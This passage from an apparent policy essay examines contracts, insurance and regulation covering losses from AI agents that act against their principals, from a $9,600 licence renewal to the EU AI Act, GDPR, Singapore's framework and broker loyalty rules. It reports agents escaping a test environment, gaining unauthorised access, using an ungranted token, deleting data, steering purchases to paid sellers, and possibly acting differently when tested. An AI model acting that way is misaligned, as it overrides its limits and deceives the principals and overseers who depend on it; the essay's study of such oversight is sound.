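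Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have a similar effect, though their wording is more general. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account and for judging whether the model's outputs suit its purpose, including when a person should review them. Anthropic supplies the service "as is", without promising that outputs are accurate or error-free. The company whose agent renewed the licence would therefore struggle to show that Anthropic had broken any promise.

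Even if the company won its claim, it might not recover much. Anthropic's terms exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits and lost data, and limit its total liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the company had paid $6,000 for the year, it could recover at most $6,000 of the $9,600. A firm whose agent had deleted its customer database would recover a much smaller share of its losses, because the terms would exclude most of them.

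The May 2026 edition of OpenAI's business terms also excluded indirect and consequential losses, as quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms. According to the site, the January edition made exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's cap has no such exceptions, although it applies only as far as the law permits.

Anthropic promises to defend customers against outsiders' claims only if the claim is that the service or its outputs infringed intellectual property. If the purchasing agent lied to a small supplier about a rival's offer and the supplier sued, this promise wouldn't cover the company using the agent.

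There is a reasonable case for leaving ordinary losses with the customer, who can set the limits and read the list on Fridays. The provider doesn't know which teams have closed, and would have to charge everyone more if it insured every purchase.

The case is weaker when many customers suffer from the same fault. In the earlier example of 5,000 companies with the same useless renewal, only the provider could have seen the pattern. But Anthropic's terms require private arbitration and rule out class actions, so each company would have to bring its own claim, which could easily cost more than the licence. A provider might still fix the fault to keep its customers, but it would have little to fear from their claims. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms, such as a promise to pay for losses from any fault the provider knew about but didn't fix.

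If the company bought its purchasing agent from a software firm that uses another developer's model, it would first have to check its contract with that firm to see who bears the loss.

### What insurers cover

For years, ordinary business insurance policies covered losses involving AI because nothing in them excluded such losses. Insurers have begun to exclude them. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes an optional exclusion that the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy wording, introduced in January 2026. Insurers can add the form, CG 40 47, to a general liability policy, which pays when a business injures other people, damages their property or harms them through its advertising. The form excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI.

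That phrase could cover a great deal. The exclusion plainly applies if an agent writes an advertisement that libels a competitor, but it is less clear whether it applies if an employee writes the advertisement from an AI summary. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, fears that broad exclusions will cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). By November 2026, exclusions were also spreading through policies that cover mistakes in professional work, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

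None of this makes much difference to the $9,600 licence. General liability insurance pays for harm to others, so it wouldn't have covered the company's own wasted money even before the exclusions.

Cyber insurance does cover some of a company's own losses, but most policies require a security event, such as an attack or an employee's unauthorised access. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) notes that an agent can cause a loss without such an event by using access the company deliberately gave it. Some insurers may treat a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" as a non-cyber event. If an agent's mistake leads to an ordinary cyber incident, such as a data breach, the insurer QBE would still cover the loss.

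A company may therefore have a better claim when its agent exceeds its limits than when the agent stays within them. The agent at PocketOS used a token that nobody had given it for the job, which looks at least somewhat like unauthorised access, whereas the purchasing agent used its own account to do its assigned work.

A few insurers, including Munich Re and AXA XL, sell cover for specific AI failures, such as a model that underperforms. Such a policy might pay for wasted renewals if the agent's error rate exceeded a limit set in the policy, though a single loss of $9,600 could be smaller than the deductible. Insurers have few past claims to base prices on, and they worry that one faulty model could cause losses at many customers at once.

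Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a start-up, has raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk with its own money. Because Harbor would pay for the mistakes it misses, it would have a strong reason to look for them. It would still need a way to tell a useless renewal from a useful one at the same price.

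### When the agent was fully authorised

In version B, the company's position is even weaker. The renewal was within the agent's actual authority, so the supplier doesn't need to rely on apparent authority. The provider can point out that its agent followed the customer's rule, and no security event occurred. Unless the supplier allows cancellation or agrees to a refund as a favour, the company loses $9,600.

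This is what Jensen and Meckling called residual loss. A company also bears such losses from its employees, and accepts them because the employees' work is worth more. It can judge an agent the same way, as long as it counts the wasted renewals as well as the hours saved.

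## What do regulators and standards bodies ask for?

Most official rules and guidance on AI agents ask companies to limit access, keep records and make sure a person can step in. Almost none would have prevented the company's $9,600 loss, because they mainly protect other people, rather than the principal, from the agent. Financial regulation is the main exception, since firms that give investment advice often have to act in the customer's interest.

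### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It binds companies that provide AI systems in the EU, organisations that deploy them there, and foreign companies if people use their systems' output in the EU. It has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover agents, but calls the Commission's thinking on them "only preliminary".

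Some rules already apply to agents, including a ban on harmful manipulation and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. The rules on oversight and record-keeping apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. These rules probably don't cover an agent that renews software licences.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of December 2, 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

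#### Intended purpose

The AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends. The provider sets this purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

"Intended purpose" under the AI Act is quite different from purpose under the proper-purpose rule in *Eclairs*, where the court asked why the company's constitution gave its directors a power. A purchasing agent sold to renew contracts serves its intended purpose even when it renews a contract nobody needs.

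The Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which can result from human behaviour or from interaction with other AI systems. For example, the provider of a system that ranks job applicants may have to consider that another company's agent could use it to decide which employees to dismiss.

#### Human oversight

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

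A stop function like this would have helped Summer Yue when OpenClaw was deleting her emails. But Article 14 requires oversight to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a high-risk system could meet the requirement and still waste its deployer's money. The oversight also depends on human attention, and human approvers often miss bad actions.

#### Deployers' duties

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires an organisation that deploys a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act covers, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

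The requirement to give overseers authority usefully prevents a deployer from appointing a junior employee who can't pause the system. The logs could also show later what an agent did. But Article 26 doesn't require the deployer to check whether the agent's decisions served the deployer's interests, presumably because lawmakers expect a company to look after its own money.

Private users are outside these duties altogether. Someone who lets an agent tidy their own inbox isn't a deployer under the Act.

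### The Commission's powers over model providers

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Providers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The Commission can consider how autonomous a model is and which tools it can use when deciding whether it belongs in that group.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* adds that the Commission's AI Office now has exclusive power to supervise a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group provides both. That should cover agents that OpenAI and Anthropic build on their own models. National authorities would generally supervise a purchasing agent from an independent software firm.

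The Commission's first major test concerns agents that escaped their limits. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The first requests to leading providers covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

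On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. A breach of the rules could cost a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

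The Commission may not have the power to act, because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a company releases a model or system. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the models reached real organisations. But the companies could argue that they never meant to test anything outside the closed environment. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission might instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

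Whatever the Commission decides, these cases are about containment. Neither involves an agent that used permitted access against its principal's interests.

### Purpose limits in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts what an organisation can do with information it is allowed to see. Article 5(1)(b) allows organisations to collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and forbids further use incompatible with those purposes. The rule binds any organisation that decides why and how to use the data, whether a person or an agent handles it.

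Suppose a purchasing agent with access to a shared mailbox finds a message about an employee's long sick leave and cancels her software licences to save money. A company rule lets the agent cancel unused licences. But the company received the information to manage her leave, and using it to cut costs may be incompatible with that purpose.

Article 6(4) lists what the company has to consider, including the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the employee. Health information gets extra protection, so the cancellation would be particularly hard to justify.

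In *Van Buren*, the US Supreme Court declined to make the reason for a search part of the test for a computer crime. The GDPR does restrict purpose, and Article 5(2) requires the organisation to be able to show that it complied. Although the two laws have different aims, the GDPR shows that a regulator can enforce limits on purpose as well as access.

The GDPR protects the person the data describes, so the company might save money by cancelling the licences and still break the law. In version A, the renewal wastes $9,600 but involves little or no personal data, so the purpose rule barely applies.

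A company could borrow the idea for its own benefit by writing down why it gave the agent each power. If the rule were "Renew contracts under $10,000 to keep software that staff use," version A would clearly breach it.

### Singapore's framework for agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives organisations detailed advice on limiting agents. Singapore launched it in January and expanded it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

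IMDA recommends least privilege, with non-transferable permissions that last only for a set time or session. A user generally shouldn't be able to give an agent more rights than the user has. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The organisation should also record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular person.

IMDA also prefers controls in software to instructions in a prompt. In its case study on OpenClaw, it warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" a safeguard written in a prompt, as apparently happened with Yue's instruction to wait. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has drafted related security advice, including a way to trace how untrusted data could move through an agent system.

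The framework calls for human approval of high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. One of its examples of unusual behaviour is a delivery route twice as long as the median. This is the same idea as the earlier rule that sends a renewal to a person if staff haven't used the software in the past month. Organisations can check that approvers are still paying attention by monitoring how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond.

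In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a business software company, applied such limits to internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how much damage a mistake could do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password reset | Complete the request without an engineer, subject to audits every two weeks |
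| 30% | Failed connection between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Change to security permissions | Nothing |

The system is sensible, but it sorts requests by type. If Dayos used it for purchasing, every small renewal with a right to cancel would probably be in the same group, including the useless ones.

IMDA uses "authority" to mean the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow, which is closer to access than to actual authority in agency law. Its definition of an unauthorised action includes skipping an approval required by an instruction or company policy. That fits version C well, but not version A, where no rule required approval. IMDA separately warns that an agent may misinterpret what its user wants.

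It also says that some risk will always remain after an organisation sets its limits, and that the organisation should decide whether that risk is tolerable. This is similar to Jensen and Meckling's concept of residual loss.

### Identity, authorisation and "least agency"

NIST, the US standards agency, is still working out what to recommend. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a non-binding concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The centre proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents, and asked for comments.

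The paper's questions include how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how an agent could prove that it has the authority to take a particular action for a user. Better answers would help a supplier find out whether a purchasing agent may sign a $10,400 contract, but neither the supplier nor the agent would learn from them whether the company still needs the product.

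OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list is voluntary guidance for developers and security teams. It covers risks such as attackers who redirect an agent's goals, agents that misuse their privileges, and rogue agents.

OWASP also recommends "least agency", which means giving an agent no more autonomy than its task needs. Under least privilege, the company would check whether the purchasing agent needs the renewal function, and least agency would add a check on whether the agent needs to decide on renewals by itself. If the company has only four renewals a week, the agent could prepare them and leave the decision to a manager.

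OWASP's entry on tool misuse includes cases where an agent stays within its privileges but uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way, such as by running up large bills. This comes closer to describing permitted actions that harm the principal than anything in the AI Act. OWASP's remedies are mostly technical, such as tighter tool permissions, spending limits and approval for risky actions. Like the limits discussed earlier, they require someone to foresee the harm.

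### Agents that buy or trade for people

Financial regulators have long dealt with people who misuse their permission to trade. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest requires a broker that recommends an investment to an ordinary customer to act in the customer's best interest and not put its own interest first. Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which includes a duty of loyalty. These duties still apply when a firm has software do the work.

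The rule for brokers also covers a series of trades. Even if each recommendation looks reasonable by itself, the broker must have a reasonable basis to believe that the series isn't excessive. Limits that apply to one purchase at a time don't cover this.

Regulators use two simple ratios to look for excessive trading:

$$\text{turnover} = \frac{\text{total purchases in a year}}{\text{average account value}}, \qquad \text{cost-to-equity} = \frac{\text{trading costs in a year}}{\text{average account value}}.$$

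US regulators often treat a turnover of 6, or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20%, as a sign of excessive trading. Suppose a broker's agent manages a $50,000 account and may spend up to $5,000 on each trade. In a year, it makes 60 purchases of $5,000, for a total of $300,000, and the trading costs are $10,500. Each trade is within the limit, but together they produce a turnover of 6 and a cost-to-equity ratio of 21%, so the investments would have to gain 21% for the customer to break even.

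The UK Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty is broader because it applies even when a firm gives no advice. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes acting in good faith and avoiding foreseeable harm.

FINRA, which regulates US brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act beyond the scope and authority their users intended, and that badly designed rewards could lead the agents to make decisions that harm investors. The report is guidance and created no new duties for brokers.

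These protections may be weaker for a customer who connects a general-purpose assistant to their own brokerage account than for one who uses the broker's own agent. The broker may only be carrying out orders, in which case it has made no recommendation, and the assistant's provider might not count as a broker or an adviser.

Consumer law is weaker on loyalty because it mostly requires businesses to be honest with their customers and doesn't require them to put the customer first. Under EU law, a trader that shows consumers search results must clearly disclose when a seller has paid for a higher ranking. If the shopping assistant that favoured the $450 offer had shown a list with that offer at the top, it would probably have had to disclose the payment. If it bought the item without showing a list, a court would have to decide whether it had provided search results at all. The general ban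 on misleading omissions might still apply, but a duty to disclose the payment wouldn't oblige the assistant to choose the $425 offer.

### Can regulators test for loyalty?

An auditor can check whether an agent has more access than it needs, whether logs exist and whether someone can stop it. The company in version A could pass all of these checks. Critics of this approach can also cite Holmstrom and Milgrom's result about measurement. If regulators reward companies for good logs and ignore whether agents serve their users, companies will put their effort into logs.

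The usual reply is that a duty of loyalty would be too vague to enforce. An auditor can't easily tell whether a $9,600 licence was a waste or a sensible reserve for a team that might reopen. A provider facing penalties for disloyalty might also make its agents ask permission for everything, which would bring back approval fatigue.

I think the reply is right about ordinary waste but too pessimistic about conflicts of interest. The trading ratios show that regulators can find measurable signs of disloyalty, even if no single number proves it. Regulators could also test a shopping agent. Suppose it chooses between two equally good offers and picks seller X in 50 of 100 test purchases. They then add a commission from seller X, and the agent picks that seller in 70 of another 100. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

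A test like this changes only what the deployer earns, which shouldn't affect a loyal agent's choice, so the regulator doesn't need to know what every customer needs. An agent that can recognise a test might behave differently in ordinary use, so regulators would also need records of real purchases and the deployer's hidden instructions. Logging rules therefore help regulators enforce loyalty, even though the rules themselves don't require it.

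Regulators could start with a narrow duty not to let undisclosed payments influence what an agent buys or recommends. The company's own reviews are better suited to waste that involves no conflict of interest, as in versions A and B, because the company can find out which licences its staff use.

### What each instrument covers

| Instrument | Binding? | Whom it covers | Access | Actual authority | Principal's interests |
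|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Partly, through powers to override and stop | No | No, the aim is to protect health, safety and rights |
| AI Act, rules for the most powerful models | Yes, enforceable since August 2026 | Model providers | Partly, through security and risk reduction | No | No |
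| GDPR, Article 5 | Yes | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | Yes, including the purpose of use | No | No, it protects the people the data describes |
| Singapore's framework | No | Organisations that deploy agents | Yes | Partly, it warns about misread intentions | Only as a risk to weigh |
| NIST's concept paper | No | Nobody yet | Yes | Partly, it asks how agents can prove delegated authority | No |
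| OWASP's list | No | Developers and security teams | Yes | Partly, through unintended uses of tools | Partly, through harmful uses of permitted tools |
| EU consumer law | Yes | Businesses dealing with consumers | No | No | Partly, through disclosure |
| Regulation Best Interest | Yes | US brokers that make recommendations to retail customers | No | No | Yes |
| UK Consumer Duty | Yes | Financial firms serving retail customers | No | No | Yes, through good faith and good outcomes |
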